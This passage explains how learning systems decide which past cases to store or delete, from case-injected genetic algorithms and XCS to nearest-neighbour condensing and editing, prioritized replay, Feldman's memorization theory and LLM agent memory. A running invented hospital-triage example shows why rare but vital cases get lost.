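Branke's program deals with one problem that changes. Louis and McDonnell (2004), in *Learning With Case-Injected Genetic Algorithms*, wanted a program that would get better at solving related problems as it worked through many of them. They borrowed from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves new problems by adapting stored solutions to old ones.

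Their system begins each problem with a random population, like any genetic algorithm. Every few generations, it replaces the worst members of the population with a few candidates from its store, called the case base. Selection, crossover and mutation then proceed as usual. Whenever a candidate beats the best score so far on the current problem, the program saves a copy, and at the end of the run it adds all these copies to the case base. The published procedure has no step for deleting cases from the case base.

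To choose cases, the program compares candidates by Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. In the simplest version it injects the cases nearest to the current best candidate. The experiments used a looser version. If strings have length $l$ and $D(I,C)$ is the distance between the current best $I$ and a stored case $C$, the chance of injecting $C$ is

$$P(C)=\frac{l-D(I,C)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(l-D(I,C_j)\right)}$$

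where $n$ is the number of stored cases. Suppose the current best policy at the front desk is 100100 and the case base holds B (000100), C (110101) and D (011011) from earlier problems. Their distances are 1, 2 and 6, so the chances are 5/9, 4/9 and zero. D was the only one of the original policies to send the feverish baby to a doctor, and it is the one case that the program will never inject here, because it differs from the current best in every position.

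The program has no way to measure how similar two problems are, so this method compares their solutions and assumes that similar solutions come from similar problems. Louis and McDonnell call the converse, that similar problems have similar solutions, a strong assumption, though they report that it worked in many domains they tried. The two amputation cases were similar but had opposite rulings, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption elsewhere.

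### Three sets of fifty problems

Louis and McDonnell tested the system on designing circuits, planning air strikes and scheduling jobs in a workshop. For each task, they generated 50 related problems for the system to attempt in sequence. They compared the system with a genetic algorithm that started from scratch on every problem.

The circuit problems came from the parity checker, a circuit that detects whether an odd number of its inputs are on. Six inputs have 64 possible patterns, and a circuit earns one point for each correct output. Louis and McDonnell made each new problem by reversing 10 to 20 of the 64 correct outputs. They ran a population of only 30 for up to 30 generations, injecting three cases every five generations.

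In the strike problems, the program assigned ten aircraft to ten targets, and successive problems differed in how risky each pairing was. In the workshop problems, it had to order the tasks of 15 jobs on 15 machines to finish as early as possible. Louis and McDonnell created variants by changing the durations of 40% of the tasks. Hamming distance doesn't suit schedules, because the orders ABCD and BCDA differ in every position even though three of the four tasks come in the same sequence. The program instead measured the similarity of two schedules by the longest sequence they share, which here is BCD.

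On all three sets, the program with a case base found better solutions in less time as it attempted more problems. It improved most on circuits. On the strike problems it mainly got faster, since the solution scores Louis and McDonnell plot all lie between about 9.76 and 9.78.

The program therefore improved with practice, while the plain algorithm did not. It is less clear whether choosing cases by likeness caused the improvement. The published comparisons are with a program that had no cases, not with one that injected cases at random, and Louis and McDonnell mention similar results on the strike problems with other ways of choosing. They also built the problems to resemble each other, and left open whether problems in practice come in sequences like these.

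### Why weaker candidates can help more

Louis and Johnson found in *Solving Similar Problems using Genetic Algorithms and Case-Based Memory* (1997) that storing only the best solution to each problem can be a mistake. They took the five-input parity checker, which has a maximum score of 32, and changed eight of its correct outputs to make a new problem. They then seeded one population with perfect solutions to the old problem and another with candidates that had scored only 28 on it.

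A perfect old circuit scores 24 on the new problem, because it gets only the eight changed outputs wrong. A circuit that scored 28 on the old problem will score about 22 on average, if its four errors fall at random. The population with the perfect solutions started ahead, but the one with the weaker solutions finished with a higher average score. With six inputs and again eight changes, perfect old solutions would start at 56 out of 64. They led to no improvement, while candidates that had scored 52 on the old problem led to fairly steady improvement.

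Across many such pairs, weaker candidates helped more as the problems became less alike, and the effect was stronger for larger problems. Louis and Johnson compare solutions to the leaves of a tree. To get from one leaf to another, a search must go back to the branch they share and then forward. An unfinished candidate is closer to that branch because the search that produced it had fixed fewer details. When the problems are very similar, the shared branch is close to the leaf, so the finished solution is the better start. When they have little in common, a random start is better than either a finished or an unfinished candidate.

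Branke doubted this reading. Louis had stored only a few candidates and kept all of them, so the weaker ones may have helped only by adding variety. If so, a memory that maintained variety in some other way could safely store only the best candidates. Louis and Johnson's results are compatible with both explanations, because they also found that strong candidates made a population lose variety quickly. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to inject strong candidates that differ from each other as much as the weak ones do.

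In either case, when nobody knows how similar the next problem will be, the practical advice is to store candidates from several stages of each search and let selection remove those that don't help. Louis and McDonnell's system does this by saving each new best candidate during a search, so its memory of a problem includes the rough early attempts as well as the final answer.

A test with a simulated robot showed another way an old success can be a poor guide. Louis and a colleague, Li, had bred separate strategies for approaching food, following walls and avoiding obstacles, and wanted one strategy for an office with several rooms. The stored scores measured how well each strategy had done in its own simple setting. When Louis and Li injected the strategies with the highest scores, the search did worse than from a random start. It did best when they first tried the stored strategies in the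 office, ranked them by how well they did there, and made sure all three behaviours were represented.

### Rules that describe situations

A case in these systems is an answer without a description of the situation it answered. Ramsey and Grefenstette added that description in a 1993 system that Branke describes. Their system labelled each stored candidate with measurements of the conditions at the time. When it met new conditions, it filled half the population with candidates that had done well in similar ones. A learning classifier system goes further by evolving the description along with the answer.

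John Holland and Judith Reitman presented the first of these systems in 1978. It stores rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that", and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the successful ones. Holland's later design also had a message list, which held the output of some rules for others to use. Other researchers struggled to make this work as he intended, and interest declined until Stewart Wilson published a simpler system, XCS, in 1995. XCS has no message list and hence no "memory" in that sense, as Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* points out. It retains its rules, but it can't take into account that a patient also came in yesterday unless somebody includes that in the description of today's visit.

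*The XCS Learning Classifier System* (2005), a tutorial, lists what each rule contains: a condition, an action, the average reward the action has brought, the typical error when that average is used as a prediction, and a fitness. The first three correspond closely to the parts of a case, $(s, d, v)$, with the condition as the situation, the action as the decision, and the average reward as a summary of many verdicts. But a rule covers a whole class of situations and does not record which ones it came from.

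Suppose three bits record whether each patient at the front desk is a newborn, has a fever, and has chest pain. A condition can also contain the symbol #, which matches either value, so ##0 matches everyone without chest pain. The program earns 1,000 points for a right decision and none for a wrong one.

When a patient arrives, the program collects all the rules whose conditions match. For each possible decision, it predicts a reward from the rules that recommend it. It usually makes the decision with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes picks one at random to learn. After receiving the reward, it updates the rules that recommended that decision and occasionally breeds two new rules from them.

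If no rule matches, the program creates one, a step called covering. For the first feverish newborn, 110, it might randomly replace the middle bit with #, producing the condition 1#0. It also picks the decision at random. Covering is the closest any of these designs comes to detecting that a situation is new, but the rule it produces is an untested guess. If the guess is "wait", the program learns that it was wrong only after the baby has been left waiting.

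### Fitness from accuracy

In earlier classifier systems, a rule's fitness depended on how much reward it brought. Wilson made it depend on how accurately the rule predicts its reward. A broad rule might be that everyone without chest pain should wait (##0), and a narrow one that feverish newborns without chest pain should wait (110). In this example, these newborns make up one in 100 of the patients without chest pain, and are the only ones among them who should not wait.

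The broad rule is right 99% of the time, so it predicts 990 points. Its average error $\varepsilon$ is 19.8, because it is usually 10 points too low and occasionally 990 too high. The narrow rule is always wrong. It predicts zero points, and that prediction is perfect. XCS turns the error into an accuracy $\kappa$, here with commonly used settings:

$$\kappa=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \varepsilon<10\\ 0.1\left(\varepsilon/10\right)^{-5} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

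| Rule | Predicted reward | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain: wait (##0) | 990 | 19.8 | 0.003 |
| Newborn with fever, no chest pain: wait (110) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Two rules that recommend waiting, calculated for the example.*

A system that bred rules for their reward would keep the broad rule and lose the narrow one. In XCS the narrow rule is the fitter, although following it is always a mistake. Fitness is a running average of a rule's accuracy relative to the other rules that apply with it. If accurate rules also cover all the other patients who should wait, the fitnesses here come out close to the accuracies in the table. The prediction for a decision is then an average weighted by fitness:

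$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_k p_k F_k}{\sum_k F_k}$$

XCS predicts a reward of about 3 points out of 1,000 for waiting when a newborn has a fever, so it keeps a record of what not to do. The case bases of Branke and of Louis and McDonnell keep no such record, because they store only candidates that scored well.

The tolerance of 10 points limits this protection. If feverish newborns are one patient in 1,000, the broad rule's average error is only 2 points, and it counts as perfectly accurate. The same happens with any exception rarer than about one in 200. XCS works with running estimates, so the broad rule's error jumps each time it fails a baby, but with a typical learning rate it falls below the tolerance again after about 20 patients. When both rules have equal fitness, the prediction for waiting rises to about 500, or higher if the broad rule has multiplied. The baby still sees a doctor as long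 as the memory holds another rule that correctly predicts 1,000 points for that decision when she arrives.

### Deletion from crowded niches

XCS has a maximum number of rules and deletes some when breeding or covering exceeds it. It picks them at random from the whole population, but a rule is more likely to be deleted if it usually applies together with many others, or if it is experienced and has low fitness. Computer scientists borrow the ecological term "niche" for a group of situations that the same rules handle, so the first condition makes deletion more likely in crowded niches.

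A memory might hold 400 rules, of which 396 deal with common complaints and apply in sets of 20, while four deal with feverish newborns and apply in sets of two. If a rule's chance of deletion is proportional to the size of its set, each common rule has a weight of 20 and each rare rule a weight of 2, and the weights total 7,928. Each deletion then has a 2 in 7,928 chance, or about one in 4,000, of removing a given rare rule.

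Say the program deletes one rule per patient and the next feverish newborn comes after 1,000 patients. The chance that a given rare rule has gone by then is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{7928}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.22$$

If the program deleted rules with equal probability, the figure would be 92%. Crowding therefore does a good deal to protect rules for rare situations, but they can still be lost. Rules breed only when a situation they apply to comes up, so nothing replaces the losses in the meantime. If the last rule for feverish newborns disappears while the broad rule remains, a version of XCS that covers only unmatched situations will not create a new rule for them, because the broad rule still matches.

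Researchers still use this machinery, often to approximate mathematical functions. In *XCSF*, which Wilson developed from XCS in 2002, each rule has a region of the input and a simple formula for predicting the output there. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes how XCSF bases a rule's fitness on its accuracy and number of copies, breeds rules that match the input, and deletes rules once the population exceeds its limit. *X-KAN* (2025) also describes merging, in which one general rule absorbs several similar ones and gains fitness for each. The aim is to fit the data with as few rules as possible. That makes sense for a smooth curve, but this kind of fitness puts a rule for a rare exception at a disadvantage, because it has few similar rules to absorb.

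### Where the scores come from

All these programs need someone else to supply the score. Branke's program rescores its memory constantly, but with a function that Branke wrote. XCS learns to predict its rewards precisely, but it would learn to predict them just as precisely if the hospital awarded 1,000 points for sending feverish newborns home.

In the strike problems, Louis and McDonnell's formula adds the effectiveness of the planned attack to the benefit of combining weapons, then subtracts the risk to the aircraft, weighted by the aircraft's value. They gave the three parts equal weight. The formula has no term for harm to civilians, so two plans that differ only in how many residents they would kill get the same score. After 50 problems, the case base is full of plans that did well by this formula and the program finds such plans faster than before, but none of that experience concerns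 whether an attack would be proportionate.

A memory can introduce considerations that the formula omits. Drewes, Louis and colleagues (2003) investigated using case injection to steer a search from the top-scoring solution towards a slightly lower-scoring one that people prefer for other reasons, such as its resemblance to a human expert's plan. An officer who cared about the residents could in principle fill the case base with plans that spared them, and the search would tend towards similar plans without any change to the formula. The program would still have no way of identifying these plans as better, and selection would keep moving the search back towards higher-scoring plans.

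## Rules for choosing which situations to keep

The memory systems of Branke and of Louis and McDonnell store solutions that scored well. A memory of situations needs a different criterion, because a situation, such as a sore throat or a chest pain, has no score to rank it by. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed rules for choosing which cases to keep, several of them simple enough to run by hand. *Fast Condensed Nearest Neighbor Rule* divides these rules into those that remove cases that add nothing, those that remove cases that are probably wrong, and those that try to do both.

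Most of these rules assume that the program uses its memory in the simplest way, by finding the stored case most like the new situation and repeating its decision (the nearest-neighbour rule). Keeping every case works well for many applications, but Wilson and Martinez (2000) note in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* that it takes up space, slows down every search, and preserves errors.

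### Ten patients

Suppose the front desk gives each patient two scores from 0 to 10, one for how abnormal the pulse, temperature and blood pressure are, and one for how sudden and severe the pain is. A doctor later enters the decision that would have been right, so decision and verdict are a single entry. The first ten records are:

| Case | Patient | Vital signs | Pain | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
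| 1 | sore throat | 1 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | sore throat | 2 | 2 | wait |
| 3 | sore throat | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 4 | sore throat | 2 | 3 | wait |
| 5 | chest pain | 7 | 7 | now |
| 6 | chest pain | 8 | 7 | now |
| 7 | stomach pain | 5 | 5 | wait |
| 8 | stomach pain | 6 | 5 | now |
| 9 | sore throat | 1 | 1 | now (typing error) |
| 10 | torn aorta | 1 | 8 | now |

*Ten invented patients, in order of arrival.*

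Cases 7 and 8 are a borderline pair, almost identical but with opposite decisions. The patient in case 9 could have waited, but someone typed the wrong decision. The man in case 10 seemed well apart from a sudden pain in his back, but the main artery from his heart was tearing. The hospital has had no other patient like him. The program has only the scores and the recorded decisions, and it measures the distance between two patients by adding up the differences between their scores.

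### Hart's rule: keep what the store gets wrong

Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule (1968) starts with one case in the store and goes through the others in turn. It adds a case only if the nearest stored case gives the wrong decision for it. It goes through the record repeatedly until a full pass adds nothing.

Here case 1 goes into the store and gives the right decision for cases 2, 3 and 4. It gives the wrong one for case 5, so case 5 goes in. Case 5 gives the right decision for case 6 but would wrongly send case 7 straight to a doctor, so case 7 goes in. The nearest stored neighbour of case 8 is now case 7, which gives the wrong decision, so case 8 goes in as well. Cases 9 and 10 are both closest to case 1, where the decision is "wait", but their own recorded decisions are "now", so both go in. A second pass adds nothing, and the store holds cases 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

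These six cases reproduce all ten recorded decisions, a property called consistency. *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) notes that consistency guarantees nothing about new patients. Hart's store is also not always the smallest consistent one. Case 5 was needed when it arrived, but case 8, once stored, gives the right decision for both chest pains, so five cases would be enough. Finding the smallest consistent store is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large record. Hart's store also depends on the order in which patients arrive.

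Hart's rule treats every recorded decision as correct, so it keeps the typing error. It also makes the error more influential. In the full record, a new patient with scores of 2 and 1 is equally close to cases 2 and 9. The condensed store no longer contains case 2, so the typing error sends the patient straight to a doctor.

Aha, Kibler and Albert measured this effect in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (1991) with IB2, which is close to Hart's rule but makes only one pass through the cases. In one run with 250 artificial cases, each measurement had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random value. IB2 stored 76 cases, and 20 of them were corrupted.

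### Wilson's rule: drop what the neighbours contradict

In 1972 Dennis Wilson (not the Wilson who designed XCS) proposed the opposite approach. His program starts with the full record and deletes every case whose label differs from the majority label of its nearest neighbours, usually three.

The rule removes case 9, the typing error, because its three nearest neighbours, cases 1, 2 and 3, are all labelled "wait". It also removes case 10, the torn aorta, whose nearest neighbours are cases 1, 3 and 4. These are much further away, but the rule takes no account of that. Case 7 is removed because two of its three nearest neighbours, cases 8 and 5, have a different label. Seven cases remain, including all four routine sore throats. The next man with a torn aorta is told to wait, because his nearest neighbour is now case 3.

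Deleting case 7 may do little harm, since the system then sends some patients with doubtful stomach pain to a doctor early. But this is luck, because the rule would have deleted case 8 instead if the hospital had seen more patients on that side of the border who could wait.

### IB3: keep cases with a good record

Aha and colleagues tried to solve the problem of errors with a program called IB3. Like IB2, it stores the cases it gets wrong, but it also counts how often each stored case would have given the right decision for similar patients who came later. It relies only on cases with a good enough record.

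A record of two out of two is weaker evidence than 200 out of 200, so IB3 uses confidence intervals. If a case was right in a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ sets the level of confidence. IB3 calculates one interval for the case's accuracy and another for how common its decision is among all patients. It accepts the case if the accuracy interval lies wholly above the frequency interval and deletes it if the accuracy interval lies wholly below. Until then the case stays on trial. Comparing accuracy with frequency gives a case that recommends an uncommon decision a lower bar to clear. Aha and colleagues require 90% confidence to accept a case but only 75% to delete one.

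Suppose 200 more patients arrive and 30% of them need a doctor at once. At 75% confidence ($z\approx1.15$), the frequency interval for "now" runs from about 26% to 34%. If the mistyped case gives the wrong decision for the next four sore throats, its accuracy interval runs from 0 to 25%. IB3 deletes the case because this interval is entirely below the frequency interval.

The torn aorta has a different problem, which is its rarity. At 90% confidence ($z\approx1.645$), the program accepts the stored case after two successes and no failures. If one patient in 1,000 has a torn aorta, the program will see about 2,000 patients before two more arrive with one. Meanwhile, it makes its decisions from the cases it has already accepted. Four patients with pulled back muscles, in great pain but otherwise well, could arrive first and cause the torn aorta case to be deleted before the program has used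 it to help anyone.

IB3 did well on average. On Hungarian heart-disease records, nearest neighbour was right 58.7% of the time when it kept every case, while IB3 was right 80.5% of the time with 7.5% of the cases. On records from Cleveland, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.0% with 7.7% of the cases. In an artificial test without noise, however, IB3 was slightly less accurate than the simpler programs because it treated some genuine borderline cases as errors. Aha and colleagues add that this problem gets worse when the data contain exceptional cases in small, scattered groups. A single case of a torn aorta is an extreme example of such a group.

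### Smyth and Keane: spare what nothing else covers

The work of Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, concerns case-based reasoning programs that have no other method to fall back on. Deleting the wrong case can leave such a program permanently unable to solve some kind of problem. Smyth and Keane therefore ask what each case contributes to the range of problems the program can solve. For a store $C$ they define

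$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C: c \text{ can solve } c'\}$$

$$\text{Reachable}(c)=\{c'\in C: c' \text{ can solve } c\}$$

A case is *pivotal* if no other case can solve it. A case is *auxiliary* if another case that can solve it covers everything it covers and more. *Support* cases form groups with the same coverage, so any one can replace the others in its group. *Spanning* cases link regions that other cases already cover. When the store is full, the program deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only if no others are left. Smyth and Keane call this footprint deletion.

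Suppose that, among the ten patients, one case can solve another if their decisions match and their distance is at most 2. The four correctly recorded sore throats then form one support group and the two chest pains another. Cases 7, 8, 9 and 10 are pivotal. With room for six cases, the program keeps one sore throat, one chest pain and all four pivotal cases, as Hart's rule did. If there were room for fewer, the definitions would give no reason to delete the typing error before the torn aorta, because each covers only itself.

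Smyth and Keane tested the method on a program that valued houses. It began with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems, and it could store up to 75 cases as it learned. With footprint deletion, the program could still solve all the problems. Deleting cases at random reduced that to 86%, and a more sophisticated rule reduced it to 80%. That rule scored each case by multiplying how often the program used it by the time it saved, then subtracting the time spent searching through it. The rule would give the torn aorta case almost no value, because a program would hardly ever use it.

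The definitions depend on an estimate, because nobody can list every future problem. Smyth and Keane assume that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems, and they warn that the method gets worse if this is false. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, add that a small store that covers many problems does not always perform well, especially when some problems are much more common than others. *Remembering to Add* chooses which cases to add instead of which to delete, but someone still has to decide what a case is worth.

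### Prioritized replay: go back to surprises

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. The simplest programs use each experience once and discard it. With experience replay, a program instead stores recent experiences and trains on them repeatedly.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed how often the program returns to each experience. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the gap between what the program expected and what it now has reason to expect:

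$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the value the program had predicted for the situation, $V(s')$ is the value it predicts for the next situation, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. In a one-step decision such as triage, $\delta$ is just the verdict minus the prediction. Each experience $i$ has a priority $p_i$ and a probability $P(i)$ of being replayed:

$$p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon \qquad P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

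The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every probability above zero. With $\alpha=0$, all experiences are equally likely to be chosen, and higher values make surprising ones more likely. Schaul and colleagues found that $\alpha=0.6$ worked well.

Suppose a partly trained network has an error of 0.1 on each routine patient (cases 1 to 6), 0.5 on each borderline patient, where its predictions favour neither outcome, and 0.9 on both the typing error and the torn aorta (cases 9 and 10). With $\alpha=0.6$, each routine patient gets about 5% of the replays and each borderline patient 14%. The typing error and the torn aorta get 20% each, so the network trains on the typing error as often as on the torn aorta.

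Replaying some experiences more often than they occurred biases what the network learns. Schaul and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by a weight:

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored experiences. They then divide all the weights by the largest one and raise $\beta$ gradually to 1 during training. At 0.4, their starting value, a replay of the torn aorta counts about 59% as much as a replay of a routine sore throat. At 1 it counts about 27% as much, which exactly cancels the extra replays. The network still sees the torn aorta more often, in smaller steps, but by the end the case has no more weight in the average than any sore throat. For an accurate average that is the right correction, but a hospital might have preferred the bias.

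Prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Schaul and colleagues say they chose which experiences to replay, not which to store. Their store kept the latest million and discarded older ones, however surprising. They also limited rewards and errors to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so a program trained this way could not register that one mistake was a hundred times worse than another.

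Surprise is a poor guide when rewards are noisy, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) favours experiences from which the program can still learn, since practice does not reduce errors caused by pure chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) bases priority on uncertainty instead. Either method might stop a network from endlessly replaying random outcomes, but the typing error is harder to catch because a network can learn a single wrong label.

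Stored priorities also go out of date, because the program recalculates an experience's error only when it replays that experience. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritized replay to training large language models and takes the age of an experience into account. A preference for fresh experience is one more disadvantage for a case that occurs once in several years.

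### Why the rules can't separate the error from the disaster

| Cases | Hart | Wilson's editing | IB3, 200 patients later | Footprint, room for six | Share of replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throats (1–4) | keeps one | keeps all | keeps those with good records | keeps one | 5% each |
| Chest pains (5, 6) | keeps one | keeps both | keeps those with good records | keeps one | 5% each |
| Borderline, wait (7) | keeps | deletes | depends on later patients | keeps | 14% |
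| Borderline, now (8) | keeps | keeps | depends on later patients | keeps | 14% |
| Typing error (9) | keeps | deletes | deletes | keeps | 20% |
| Torn aorta (10) | keeps | deletes | does not use | keeps | 20% |

*What each rule does with the ten patients, calculated for the example.*

No rule in the table keeps the torn aorta in use and also removes the typing error. Each rule depends on whether other cases contradict a record, whether they can replace it, or whether the program failed to predict it, and the two records (cases 9 and 10) are alike in all these respects.

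The typing error has three contradicting neighbours within a distance of 2, whereas the torn aorta has no neighbours that close. Most of the rules ignore this difference. A better rule might delete a case only if at least two close neighbours contradict it and none agree. That rule would delete case 9 and keep the other nine, including both borderline patients.

This works because the error was in the record of a common kind of patient. If the clerk had mistyped the record of someone with a disease the hospital has seen only once, that record would also have no close neighbours, and nothing in the store would distinguish it from the record of the torn aorta. To find the mistake, the hospital would need information from outside the store, such as a surgeon's report, a second opinion or another patient with the same disease.

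### Feldman's argument for memorizing single cases

Deleting every situation that has occurred only once can make a program less accurate, even if all mistakes count equally. Feldman (2019) showed this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for long-tailed data, which contain a few common types and many rare ones.

He begins with a definition of memorization. If a learning method $A$ trains on a dataset $S$, the degree to which it memorizes the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ is

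$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is the trained program and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. It is the difference the example makes to the program's success on that same example. For a nearest-neighbour program with the ten patients, case 4 scores 0, because its neighbours would give the right answer without it. Cases 7, 8, 9 and 10 each score 1.

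Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to fit such examples. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{error}\;\geq\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{single examples the program gets wrong})$$

Both the errors and the number of examples are averages over possible datasets. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the expected share of future situations that belong to a type seen exactly once so far.

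A made-up hospital with a record of 1,000 patients shows why $\tau_1$ can be large enough to matter. Besides the common complaints, there are 100 unusual diseases that each affect one patient in 1,000, and 100,000 extremely rare ones that each affect one in a million. On average, about 37 of the unusual diseases will appear in the record exactly once, as will about 100 of the extremely rare ones. Remembering the 37 helps with 3.7% of future patients, while remembering the 100 helps with only 0.01%. The program can't tell from a single appearance which group a disease belongs to, so it has to remember all 137 to get the 3.7%.

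Feldman gives a larger example with 50,000 types and 50,000 samples, in which the frequency of each type is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their type. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a program that doesn't fit those samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

The argument assumes that the program can't work out the right answer for a rare type from the other data. If records may be wrong, it also assumes that the recorded answer is still more likely to be right than any other. The smaller that difference in likelihood, the less harm there is in ignoring the example. Memorizing a mislabelled example of a common type is unnecessary and can do harm, so deleting case 9 is right.

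Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard collections of images. They found that the memorized examples included mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images. Networks trained without the memorized examples were significantly less accurate. Many memorized training images looked similar to an image in the test set, and removing the training image made the network worse at classifying the test image.

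These pairs suggest a way to tell useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, explains that the two look the same if one measures only how each example affects the model's prediction for that same example. The useful ones also improve the prediction for at least one other example. But a hospital can measure that improvement only after a similar patient arrives, and by then it may already have needed the first patient's record.

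More recent work extends and qualifies the argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorizing rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features. A program that remembered one patient with a torn aorta and another whose heart drugs hid a racing pulse might do better with a patient who had both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a separate proof, based on information theory, that some settings require memorizing single examples. It cautions that it is unclear how closely these settings resemble typical datasets, and that memorizing can reduce performance when many labels are wrong.

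### Which mistakes the rule counts

Feldman's result is about how many mistakes a system makes, not how serious they are. If torn aortas affected one patient in a million, forgetting the only case would barely reduce accuracy. The reason to keep it would be that the mistake is fatal, and none of the formulas above include how serious a mistake is.

A designer could put it in. Let $q$ be the chance that an isolated record is correct, $H$ the harm of making a similar patient wait if the record is correct, and $C$ the cost of sending that patient to a doctor unnecessarily if it is not. Keeping the record is worthwhile if

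$$qH>(1-q)C$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the program should keep the record only if it is more likely right than wrong. If missing a torn aorta is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary consultation, the program should keep the record even if the record has only a 0.2% chance of being right. The same evidence leads to opposite decisions, depending on a ratio that someone has to choose. The rules that leave out $H$ and $C$ in effect set this ratio to 1, and their designers may never have considered whether that suits a hospital.

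Privacy involves a similar choice. Training methods that give strong privacy guarantees can't memorize individual labels. In one comparison that Feldman cites, a network that read house numbers in photographs was right 92.8% of the time without such a guarantee and 82.7% with one. He argues that accuracy drops more for less common groups, so a hospital that protects every patient's record this way may treat its unusual patients worse.

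The hospital can find out later which records were wrong for most triage decisions, but not for a normative decision such as the ruling about Mr B. Suppose a store held his case and three similar ones in which judges had ordered an amputation. Wilson's editing would delete Jackson's ruling, just as it deleted the typing error. Hart's rule would keep it, along with any ruling that really was a mistake. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether a judge who departs from similar rulings has probably made an error or has noticed something the others missed.

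## Language-model agents that store their own past attempts

A language-model agent can learn without any change to the model's weights by storing past attempts and reading the relevant ones before a new task. Everything it learns this way is in the store. Suppose a doctor asks such an agent how many patients received a certain drug last year. The agent searches its store for the most similar past questions and adds them to the model's input, along with the code it wrote to answer them. The model then writes code for the new question and runs it. An evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another call to a language model, decides whether the attempt is worth storing. The agent also deletes old records from time to time.

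The classical retention rules mostly assume a program that repeats the decision of the nearest stored case. A language model can adapt a stored attempt or ignore it, so a bad record might do less harm.

### Four rules for adding records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for which records to keep in memory, using three agents. They gave 2,392 questions to an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, 2,000 road scenes to one that predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and 1,200 samples of network traffic measurements to one that identifies the type of attack. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in its memory.

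The first rule never adds anything, so the memory stays fixed. The second adds every attempt. The third adds only the attempts that a language model rates as good enough. The fourth adds only those that a "human" evaluator approves, but this evaluator was a program that compared each attempt with the known answer. Xiong and colleagues used the program because they could not have a person check thousands of attempts. The results for this rule therefore show how well a memory can work when the evaluations are almost perfect.

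| Retention rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add what matches the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| The same, deleting unused records | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
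| The same, deleting by track record | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| The same, deleting on both grounds | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

*Success rates, with the final number of stored records in brackets, from Xiong and colleagues. The last three rows add only attempts that match the known answer.*

On health records and driving, agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored no new ones. On network intrusion, with 1,200 samples, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the first three rules are indistinguishable.

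The language model judged attempts leniently. On the health-records task, it accepted any attempt that the agent signalled it had finished. This added about 1,780 records to the memory, but only about 750 of the agent's answers were right, so more than half of the added records must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as it did with a fixed memory. On the driving task, however, it did somewhat better with a fixed memory of 180 correct examples than with 1,161 records of mixed quality.

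Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found similar trends.

### Deleting by use and by track record

Xiong and colleagues also tried three rules for deleting stored attempts. One removes attempts that the agent has hardly used. For tasks involving health records, that meant any attempt it had not retrieved during the last 200 tasks. This cut the memory from 1,012 attempts to 302 without lowering the success rate.

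Another rule works by track record. Let $f_i$ be the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$, and $u_m$ the evaluator's score for the $m$-th task in which it did so. After about five retrievals, the agent deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}u_m\leq\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold, set at 0.7 for health records when the evaluator knew the answers. The idea resembles that of IB3, which also judged a stored case by how well it served later ones.

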